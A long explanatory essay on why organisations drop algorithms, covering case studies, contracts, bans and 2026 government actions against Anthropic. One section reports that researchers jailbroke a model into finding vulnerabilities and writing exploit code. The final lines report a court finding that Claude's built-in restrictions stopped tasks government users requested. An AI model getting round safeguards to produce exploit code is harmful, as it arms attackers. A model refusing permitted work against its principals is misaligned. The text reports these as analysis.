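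A fair comparison has to be blind. Suppose a team has saved the tool's answers to 20 typical requests from June. It runs the requests again, pairs the old and new answers in random order, and asks a colleague who doesn't know which is which to pick the better answer in each pair. If nothing has changed, the colleague will prefer the old answer in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time. If the tool has declined so much that the old answer is better three times in four, this will happen about 62% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 30. If the team initially thought a decline was 10% likely, such a result would raise that probability to 77%, while a result below 15 would lower it to about 4%.

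The team should also find out how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same opinion survey twice. The March version changed 2.8% of its answers between runs and the June version 7.0%, but 27% of the answers differed between March and June. Without the repeat runs, a sceptic could have attributed the whole difference to chance. Saving answers in advance matters because a provider may withdraw the old version before anyone tests it.

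Finally, the team needs to count its misses as well as its hits. If a tool has a fault in 6 of 52 weeks, and staff feel uneasy in 3 of those weeks and 9 of the other 46, their hit rate is 50%, their false-alarm rate is about 20%, and a week of unease has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. A team that remembers only the three times it was right will think its instincts are much better than that. The record will also overstate the staff's accuracy if they look for faults only when they feel uneasy, because the faults that nobody sensed will be missing from it. To find those, the team has to run the same test in a few randomly chosen weeks when nobody feels uneasy.

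## How organisations come to abandon an algorithm

Nurses or programmers who find that a tool has got worse can rarely retire it themselves. Somebody with authority over the budget, contract or policy has to decide, and may be hearing from lawyers, journalists and politicians as well as staff. Two research teams have collected cases of such decisions, one by looking for campaigns against algorithms and the other for government systems that officials had cancelled or paused.

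### Forty campaigns

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted organisations to give up. They searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted activists and other researchers, and ran extra web searches for cases outside the United States and Europe. They then built a timeline for each case from news articles, court documents and other public sources. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 by the time of writing.

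The 60% comes from cases chosen for their plentiful public documentation, and a product counted as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it, so the figure does not estimate how often campaigns succeed. The definition of abandonment also covers only responses to actual or potential harm, which leaves out a hospital that drops a tool because it adds nothing, as UC Davis did with the BioButton alerts.

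Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns into six phases:

- **Discovery.** Outsiders learn that the algorithm exists or that it may do harm. Pittsburgh's residents learned of a pilot of predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will happen, about 20 months after it began.
- **Diagnosis.** Critics test the algorithm's outputs or investigate how people designed it. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 home-care patients.
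- **Dissemination.** Critics take their findings to the press, social media or the street.
- **Dialogue.** The algorithm's owner answers the critics, sometimes by denying the problem.
- **Decision.** The owner repairs, keeps or abandons the algorithm, or a court or legislature steps in.
- **Death.** The organisation moves to another process and may or may not deal with the algorithm's past effects.

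A campaign can repeat phases or skip them, and its speed varies widely. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder. An executive accused the activist of lying, but two days later the association announced it would shut Tessa down. Where courts or regulators forced the decision, it usually took years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before the state settled over an algorithm that had cut care budgets.

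Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, and few explained why. Those who gave a reason usually cited harm, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts also influenced some decisions. Without an explanation, other users of the same product struggle to learn from a withdrawal because they cannot tell whether the tool failed or its owner ran out of money.

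Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did not revisit the decisions they had already made with it. A recruiter, for example, might drop a biased screening tool without reconsidering the applicants it had rejected. Vendors could also keep selling the algorithm elsewhere. PredPol, a predictive policing company, had contracts with dozens of US cities while others, such as Palo Alto, dropped it, and it later changed its name to Geolitica.

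### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for cancellations whether or not anyone had campaigned for them. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. By September 2020 they had found 61 cases in which governments, or occasionally vendors, had cancelled, paused or banned a system. Agencies had put the system into use in 31 cases, had piloted it in 9 and were still developing it in 3. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums adopted in advance, many of them on facial recognition.

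| Factor in the decision | Cases (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
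| Vendor withdrew the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because most cases had several factors. Nine of the 19 "legal action" cases were city councils banning a technology, which requires no proof that it did anything wrong. The other ten were legal challenges, eight of which succeeded.

Redden and colleagues warn that they identified the factors mostly from published material, and that the influence of the press is particularly hard to establish. A critical article may cause a cancellation, but a journalist may also write one because officials are already unhappy with the system.

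The study did not record how many cases involved proven harm, but its case summaries allow a rough count. About 16 describe documented harm, such as thousands of false fraud accusations, or an adverse ruling by a court or regulator. About 45, roughly three in four, describe neither. The 18 advance bans account for many of these, since an unused system cannot have done harm, but even without the bans, cases with neither are the majority.

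Some of these 45 systems had still failed badly in testing. The developers of a tool for predicting gun and knife crime had claimed an accuracy of up to 75%, but West Midlands Police measured 14% to 19% in its own area and never used the tool in active policing. Others were not worth the money. Bristol's system for checking benefit claims did not save staff the expected work, and Kent Police found it hard to show that PredPol had helped reduce crime.

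Harm was not necessary for an organisation to abandon an algorithm, and even proven harm did not guarantee that it would do so quickly. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly told many benefit recipients that they owed the government money, and it ran for nearly four years despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Michigan used a faulty fraud-detection system for about two years.

### Oregon drops a tool after a story about another one

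In 2018 Oregon began giving its child-abuse hotline workers a risk score for each family. The state's Department of Human Services modelled the tool on the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners had often overridden faulty scores. According to a research brief from the department, the software combined the current report with 18 months of the department's records. One of its two estimates was the likelihood that a child would enter substitute care within two years.

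In April 2022 the Associated Press reported on research into the Pennsylvania tool, which when new had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations. On 19 May Oregon officials told staff by email that the hotline would stop using the state's own tool at the end of June (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). Johnson and colleagues say the decision came two weeks after the story, but by these dates the gap was at least 19 days.

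Oregon gave two reasons for dropping the algorithm. The email said that the decision was based on "extensive analysis" and that the change would reduce disparities in the state's choice of families to investigate. A spokesman said the algorithm was no longer necessary because it would not work with the state's new screening process. He declined to say more about the disparities.

The story was weaker evidence against Oregon's tool than against Pennsylvania's, because Oregon had used only its own child-welfare data and had added a "fairness correction" intended to offset racial bias. The shared design was a good reason to check Oregon's tool for the same problem, but it didn't show that the tool had it. The "extensive analysis" may have settled the question, but without the results, another state with a similar tool could learn only that Oregon had lost confidence in its own.

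It is also unclear how much the story mattered. The spokesman said officials had long been considering changing their investigations process. But Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the department about racial bias after the story, presented the decision as a response to his concerns. Both accounts could be true if the story brought forward a change that was already likely. An internal document from before April recommending the new process would support the spokesman's account, while a plan to keep the algorithm for another year would support Wyden's.

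Oregon had also paused a second algorithm, which helped decide when children in foster care could return to their families. The stated reason was inadequate data. Researchers were reworking the model, but the spokesman had "no expectation that it will be unpaused soon", and Ho and Burke report no date or test for ending the pause.

### Why HireVue stopped analysing faces

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants from recorded video interviews, and the assessment used to include their facial expressions. EPIC (2021), a US privacy group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, that the company's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. The complaint was an accusation and did not establish a violation.

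HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports the company's explanation that software had become better at analysing language and that, according to internal research, visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". EPIC reports that HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry.

These reasons fit together, because a feature that adds little accuracy is not worth much controversy. EPIC complained before HireVue removed the feature, but that doesn't show which reason mattered more. If HireVue published its research, outsiders could at least check whether the feature had stopped being useful or had never been useful.

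RecruitingDaily's *HCM Talent Technology Roundup Jan 22, 2021* (2021) reports that HireVue announced the end of its facial analysis alongside a third-party audit, which found that the company's assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. According to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021), the software still used intonation and behaviour after the change. This could satisfy employers who objected only to face analysis, but those who doubted that software should judge people by their manner still had the same reason to leave.

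### What keeps organisations from leaving

Organisations may keep a failing system because they have already spent a lot on it. That money is a sunk cost, which they cannot recover whether they keep the system or abandon it, so it should not affect the decision. Psychologists call it *escalation of commitment* when people put more resources into a failing course of action because of what they have already invested.

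In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to act as executives and allocate research money to a company's divisions. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. When someone else had made the first choice, or the division had done well, students gave it an average of between $8 million and $9.5 million. The students seem to have been justifying their earlier decision, which suggests that the manager who bought a tool should not decide alone whether to keep it.

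HealthSMART, an electronic health record project in the Australian state of Victoria, looks like escalation. The government budgeted A$240 million and planned to finish in 2007. The American software it had bought did not suit local hospitals, and developers had to rewrite much of it. The cost had reached A$566 million by the time the state cancelled the project in 2012. Cost overruns alone don't prove escalation, though. If finishing a project will cost another A$50 million and bring benefits worth A$80 million, continuing is sensible however much the project has already cost. Managers may have made that calculation honestly several times and been too optimistic each time.

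Evidence from working organisations is less clear than Staw's experiment. Furneaux and Wade (2011) surveyed senior information-systems managers at US organisations about whether they intended to replace a system. Past investment did not significantly reduce that intention, although earlier theory and research had suggested it would. The two results may be compatible. Staw found escalation mainly among people responsible for a choice that had gone wrong, while a manager in the survey might have inherited the system or been happy with it. A survey of intentions could also miss escalation, because few managers would admit to keeping a system to protect their reputation.

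Integration had a clearer effect. Managers were more likely to plan a replacement if the system had few technical connections to other systems. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar "domino effect", in which removing one algorithm forces changes in everything that depends on it. A standalone chatbot is easy to switch off, but when courts ruled against an algorithm that allocated home care, officials had to quickly work out a new way to assess people.

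A contract can be another obstacle. In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year agreement with IBM to automate decisions on welfare benefits. Thousands of people wrongly lost benefits. The state cancelled the $1.3 billion contract after less than three years, then spent years in court with IBM. Agencies can avoid such disputes by waiting for a contract to expire. Houston's school district did this in 2016 with software for evaluating teachers, which teachers had already challenged in court.

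The lack of an alternative can also keep a system in use. Oregon had a replacement ready, so hotline workers still had a tool when the state stopped using the algorithm. A hospital that no longer trusts a tool may have to keep using it while recruiting, if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend budgeting for a back-up plan when introducing an algorithm.

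### Complaining and leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation's declining performance, *exit* (leaving) and *voice* (complaining in the hope of improvement). When users leave, a company can see that it has a problem but not what the problem is. Complaints can identify the problem, as users' examples did when Claude Code got worse, but a company can more easily ignore them if the people complaining have nowhere else to go. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work.

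This distinction helps explain why, in the 40 campaigns, consumer products were abandoned faster than algorithms that organisations used on other people. A customer who dislikes a chatbot can complain, leave or both. A family that a child-welfare agency has scored can't take its case to a competing agency, and may not know that the score exists. It has to rely on voice, often through lawyers, journalists or politicians who can make the agency listen.

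Hirschman also pointed out that the customers who care most about quality may leave first, and they are often the best at explaining what is wrong. If the most demanding hospitals let their contracts for a diagnostic tool expire without saying why, the vendor loses its best critics and the remaining hospitals don't learn about the problem. A customer who leaves can prevent this by telling the vendor and other users the reason.

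Furneaux and Wade's survey gives two further reasons why organisations abandon a system: it lacks capabilities they need, or support for it is hard to get. Either can apply even if the system has broken no rule. The government cases include examples of both. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor, and Durham Police said that its software for predicting reoffending was "no longer being supported".

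### How distrust spreads between organisations

Several organisations may drop the same product within a few weeks because they have all read the same evidence, because they are copying one another, or because the people in charge fear blame if they are the last to act. The timing therefore doesn't prove that each organisation found something wrong with the product on its own.

**Shared evidence** played a large part in the reaction to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had collected more than three billion photos from the web. After a New York Times article in January 2020, New Jersey's attorney general, who said he had not heard of the company until that week, stopped the state's police from using its app. In February, Toronto's police chief learned that some of his officers had been trying the app and ordered them to stop. These two withdrawals are not independent findings,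 because both followed the same news coverage. New Zealand's police ran their own trial and decided against the product because it produced disappointing matches. Their trial provided new evidence about how well it worked.

**Imitation** adds little or no information about whether an app is insecure. Suppose governments ban 60% of insecure apps and 20% of secure ones, so one ban has a likelihood ratio of 3. If 1% of apps are insecure and three governments investigate independently, three bans have a combined ratio of 27 and raise the probability that the app is insecure to about 21%. If the second and third governments copy the first, the ratio remains 3 and the probability is about 3%.

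Organisations that watch others don't always copy them. Police in the Swiss canton of Solothurn watched two other forces use PRECOBS, a system that forecasts burglaries, and then did their own evaluation. They decided against the system because they saw no clear benefit, although several other Swiss forces were using it.

**Fear of blame** can lead an official to drop a product that benefits the organisation. For example, an app might save a department $50,000 a year but have a 1% annual chance of causing a leak that would cost $2 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so the department gains $30,000 a year on average by keeping the app. But the official who approves it gets little credit for the saving and most of the blame for a leak. The risk of blame grows once other departments have banned the app, because the official can no longer say that the danger was unforeseeable. The same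 fear can keep a bad system in place if dropping it would mean admitting that buying it was a mistake.

### The DeepSeek bans of 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said it had built a model to rival ChatGPT at much lower cost. Within weeks, several governments had restricted its app. The dates below come mainly from Al Jazeera's *Which countries have banned DeepSeek and why?*, Claims Journal's *Government Regulators Increase Scrutiny of DeepSeek for Security and Privacy* (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026).

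| Date in 2025 | Who acted | Decision and stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 28–30 January | Italy's data protection authority | Asked how DeepSeek handled personal data, then restricted its use of Italians' data for lack of information |
| By 1 February | Texas | Banned the app from government devices over fears of infiltration |
| By 3 February | Taiwan | Banned the app in government departments over security |
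| Early February | India's finance ministry | Asked staff to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek to protect confidential documents |
| Early February | Australia | Banned the app from government devices over security |
| 6 February | South Korean ministries | Blocked the app on work devices over security |
| Mid-February | South Korea's data protection authority | Halted new downloads |
| July | Czech Republic | Banned DeepSeek's services in public administration over data security |

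None of these stated reasons was an actual injury or leak. The OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025) classifies the Texas ban as a response to a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm, because the news coverage described no malfunction or actual damage.

The speed of the first bans on DeepSeek is weak evidence that governments imitated one another, although Lim (2025), in *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*, presents South Korea as following Australia and Taiwan. The app became famous everywhere at once, so governments acting independently would also have acted at about the same time. They could also all read the privacy policy in which the company says it stores users' information in China, as GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* points out. A government worried about Chinese access to its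 data could object to that without waiting for anyone else.

The scope of each decision is more informative, because a government that copies another's ban will tend to copy its scope too. India's finance ministry also covered ChatGPT in its decision, so it was evidently worried about putting official documents into any outside chatbot. State-run Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power had blocked all AI services before South Korea's trade ministry acted, according to Tech.co's *Which Countries Have Banned DeepSeek Already?*. These decisions look like separate policies on AI, so they are poor evidence of anything specific to DeepSeek.

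Tech.co reports that Australia's national broadcaster, its postal service and the operator of its broadband network all banned DeepSeek internally, although the government's ban did not apply to them. They must have been persuaded by the evidence, followed the government's lead or feared criticism if they didn't. The broadcaster told its staff that it had "assessed the risks" and agreed with the government, but a statement of agreement issued after the government's ban would be expected in all three cases. A written assessment that predated the ban, or that reached a different conclusion on some point, would be good evidence of independent judgement.

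Governments can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In early February, Russia's president told the country's largest bank to work with Chinese researchers on AI, according to Claims Journal. Storing data in China is a much bigger problem for a government that regards China as a threat than for one that regards it as a partner.

The stated reasons also indicate what could end each ban. Italy's regulator said it lacked information, which DeepSeek could in principle supply. AFP's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans* notes that the same regulator had blocked ChatGPT only briefly in 2023. AFP also reports that Taiwan objected to DeepSeek as a Chinese product that could endanger national security, and the company could not change the product's origin by answering questions. If Italy lifted its restriction after getting satisfactory answers, a government that had relied on Italy's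 concerns should reconsider its own ban, while one that had acted mainly to avoid blame would probably keep it.

A hospital considering DeepSeek should therefore not count these decisions as eight separate warnings. Most of them concern where the company keeps its data and which government might access it. That matters a great deal if staff type patients' details into the app, but much less if the hospital runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers. The bans provide almost no evidence about whether the model's medical answers are good.

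## What contracts and laws allow when nobody is at fault

A customer usually needs little or no justification to end its own contract. Officials generally need more to bar a supplier from government work or to force changes to a product that other people use.

### Leaving without giving a reason

The simplest way to leave a contract is to let it expire. The customer doesn't have to prove anything and owes nothing for later years. But many software subscriptions renew automatically, so a hospital with doubts about a tool may have to give notice before a deadline or pay for another year. US federal contracts often run for a base year followed by optional years. An agency can decline an option, and a vendor who objects has little chance in court without evidence of something like bad faith.

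*Termination for convenience* lets a party end a contract early without alleging a breach. A private customer has this right only if its contract includes it. Federal agencies almost always have it, because the standard clause for commercial purchases lets the government cancel all or part of a contract "for its sole convenience". The contracting officer decides, and the vendor must stop work as soon as it receives notice.

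The vendor gets a share of the price equal to the share of work done, plus reasonable charges it can show resulted from the termination. Suppose an agency cancels a $120,000, twelve-month contract after five months, and the vendor has $8,000 of server costs it can't cancel. The agency owes $50,000 for the work and $8,000 for the servers, but nothing for the profit the vendor expected from the other seven months.

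Courts presume that officials acted in good faith, so an agency that has only lost confidence in a tool can safely terminate for convenience. Termination for default is riskier because the agency has to show that the vendor broke the contract. If a federal agency fails to show this, the contract treats the cancellation as one for convenience, and the agency pays the vendor on those terms. Indiana alleged breach when it cancelled its welfare contract with IBM, which helps explain why the two sides spent years in court.

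### Planning to switch a system off

A legal right to stop using an AI tool is of little use if nobody knows how to run the service without it. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, tells organisations to have procedures for retiring AI systems safely and to decide who is responsible for deactivating a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests considering which other systems depend on the tool and how to move to a replacement.

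The framework is voluntary and sets no numerical threshold. Unease alone does not trigger deactivation, because someone must first find a mismatch between what the system does and what it is meant to do. A hospital could cover vaguer doubts by adding its own trigger for deactivation, such as a vendor's failure to answer a safety question within 30 days.

Federal agencies must follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A diagnostic tool in a veterans' hospital would normally qualify. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing before use, a written impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. If a use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must safely discontinue it.

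Under these rules, an AI tool can't stay in use if required checks are missing. A hospital would have to switch off a tool with a perfect record if nobody had assessed its impact. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The vendor has no formal role in either decision.

### What the government showed about Kaspersky

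Some US agencies used antivirus software from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to identify Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. The department acted under a law that lets it issue binding orders about a "known or reasonably suspected" security threat, vulnerability or risk.

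The department's main public arguments were that antivirus software has broad access to a computer's files, that some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and that Russian law let intelligence agencies compel the company's help. Its case therefore rested on what Russia could do with the software, whether or not the company cooperated. In October, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky software to find secret US files, but the department's case did not depend on those reports. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy.

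The department invited Kaspersky to respond in writing, considered its reply and confirmed the order in December. That month a new law also banned the company's products throughout the federal government. Kaspersky sued over both. It argued that the law was a *bill of attainder*, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids.

A district judge dismissed Kaspersky's cases in May 2018, and a federal appeals court agreed in November. The appeals court held that the law was meant to protect government computers, and that losing one customer, even a large one, was unlike the punishments the Constitution forbids. Congress did not have to prove that Russia had already exploited the software. It also did not have to ban every company with similar ties, because it could deal with the most urgent threat first. The court did not rule on the department's order, since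 the law would have kept Kaspersky out anyway.

The Kaspersky case shows that a government can exclude a supplier because of its position rather than its conduct. Kaspersky's access to files and exposure to Russian law made an attack possible and potentially very damaging, but didn't show how likely one was. Agencies could also buy other antivirus software, so a mistaken ban would do them little harm. But the courts upheld an act of Congress, and Congress has more freedom to choose the government's suppliers than an official who must follow a statute.

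### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

Two US statutes let officials exclude a supplier over *supply-chain risk*, roughly the risk that someone will sabotage or subvert a product to spy on or disrupt the systems that use it. Neither requires a past violation, because both concern what might happen. The Pentagon used them against Anthropic in early 2026, which led to litigation in two courts.

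| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Head of the Defense Department or a military department | Head of any executive agency |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, with an exception for urgent cases |
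| Challenge | No bid protest if the official restricts disclosure of the reasons | Petition to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days |

Both statutes formally make exclusion a last resort, because the official must state in writing that it is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available (PolicyRisk, *Title 10, §3252*; CustomsMobile). For example, an official who fears that a model could leak secrets should first consider running it on isolated government computers.

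The version of the defence statute on Civic Source requires two senior officials to jointly recommend exclusion, based on an intelligence assessment that there is a "significant supply chain risk". The version on PolicyRisk, apparently newer, only requires an official to consult procurement or other relevant officials. That official can then act with less evidence from others, but must still make written findings.

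The civilian statute gives a supplier a better chance to correct a mistake. If an agency wrongly believes that a company stores its data abroad, the company can send evidence before the decision. Under the defence statute, the company may learn of the belief only afterwards, or never, because the official can withhold the reasons.

### When a system complies and is still a risk

Article 82 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems that comply with the Act but still endanger health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The national market surveillance authority must require the company responsible for such a system to remove the risk. The Act's high-risk category includes many uses in areas such as medicine, hiring and policing.

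Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, if the authority has "sufficient reason" to consider a system a risk, it must first evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 82 applies only if the system complies and the authority still finds a risk.

Suppose a hospital triage tool meets every requirement, but tired staff routinely follow its low-risk ratings without examining the patient. The authority might order the provider to change how the tool displays those ratings. The European Commission's *Article 82* refers to "all appropriate measures" and, unlike Article 79, does not mention withdrawal or recall. It probably still allows either if nothing else would remove the risk.

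EU law normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts, except in urgent cases. The authority's country must also tell the European Commission and the other member states what risk it found and what it did. The Commission then consults the company, evaluates the measure and decides whether it was justified. The authority might start this process on a suspicion, but it needs a finding to issue an order, and other officials will check that finding.

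In July 2026 the EU amended the Act without changing Article 82, which has applied since 2 August. But the amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. According to the Council of the EU, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until these rules apply, Article 82 will cover few or no systems, because it is limited to high-risk systems that comply with the Act.

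Even after those dates, the Act will generally apply to high-risk systems that were already on the market only if their design changes significantly, according to the amendment published on EUR-Lex. A hiring tool that a private company introduces in early 2027 and never substantially alters may therefore stay outside Article 82. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

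The amendment also puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and gives the office the powers of a national authority over them. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

### The models that disappeared for 18 days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

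The department used an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, such letters have often restricted chip exports to specific customers in China, but an order covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and an "unacceptable risk" that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It also notes that the department had previously said that using software remotely was not an export, and that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access.

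These grounds explain what the department feared but not why it acted that day. The letter gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company says officials described a possible *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, but gave it only verbal evidence. The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

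The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes former White House AI adviser David Sacks as saying that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

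Both descriptions could be accurate, because code that exploits a vulnerability can be a weapon even if weaker models can also write it. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon report did not reveal a new danger, but weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have done with the same technique. The government has published no test showing that the technique went further.

Whether the jailbreak was a clear violation is also debatable. The safeguards should have blocked the requests, but Anthropic had said at launch that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak. If testers could find a narrow jailbreak in 95% of unacceptably dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones, finding one would raise the odds that a model was unacceptably dangerous by only about 6%. A jailbreak that unlocked abilities no other public model had would be much stronger evidence.

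On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. He wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Mythos had fewer technical safeguards than Fable but came back first, so control over who used it must have mattered. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

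By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

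Only the filter fixed the reported problem. If the jailbreak was the whole reason for the order, the filter should have been enough to end it without the promises. Anthropic says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the original order is harder to justify, although officials could still have thought that such a capable model needed stronger safeguards.

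Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He added that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new releases.

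The order therefore affected far more people than a typical contract cancellation, but Anthropic had no chance to respond before it took effect. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn it, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the lawsuit did not settle whether the order was lawful.

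## How two courts judged the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The lawsuit over Fable 5 ended before a judge could rule, but two courts ruled on an earlier government decision about Anthropic. In March 2026 the Department of War, or Pentagon, designated the company a supply-chain risk under both the defence statute and the civilian one. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation under the defence statute unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the civilian statute by two votes to one. The government had not shown that Anthropic ever tried to interfere with a military system, so both courts had to decide what can justify a fear that a vendor will do so.

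### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Lin sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could pick and attack a target without a human decision.

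That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. He also repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

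On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and, by an account the government does not dispute, said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

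Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The paperwork came afterwards. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and within days the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In a 4 March email to Amodei about the latest contract wording, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here."

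### Two interim decisions

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, because challenges under the civilian statute go straight to the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the defence statute while her case continued.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation made under the civilian statute but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict.

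The April decision is weak evidence about how risky Anthropic was. A court can refuse to suspend a doubtful order if it thinks wrongly suspending it would do more damage than wrongly leaving it in force. After the decision, Anthropic had temporarily blocked one designation but remained subject to the other.

### Refusals and a question about an operation

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the civilian statute. He gave three reasons at the start of the opinion:

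- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to stop it doing things the company wants to prevent.
- Those restrictions had, more than once, stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested.
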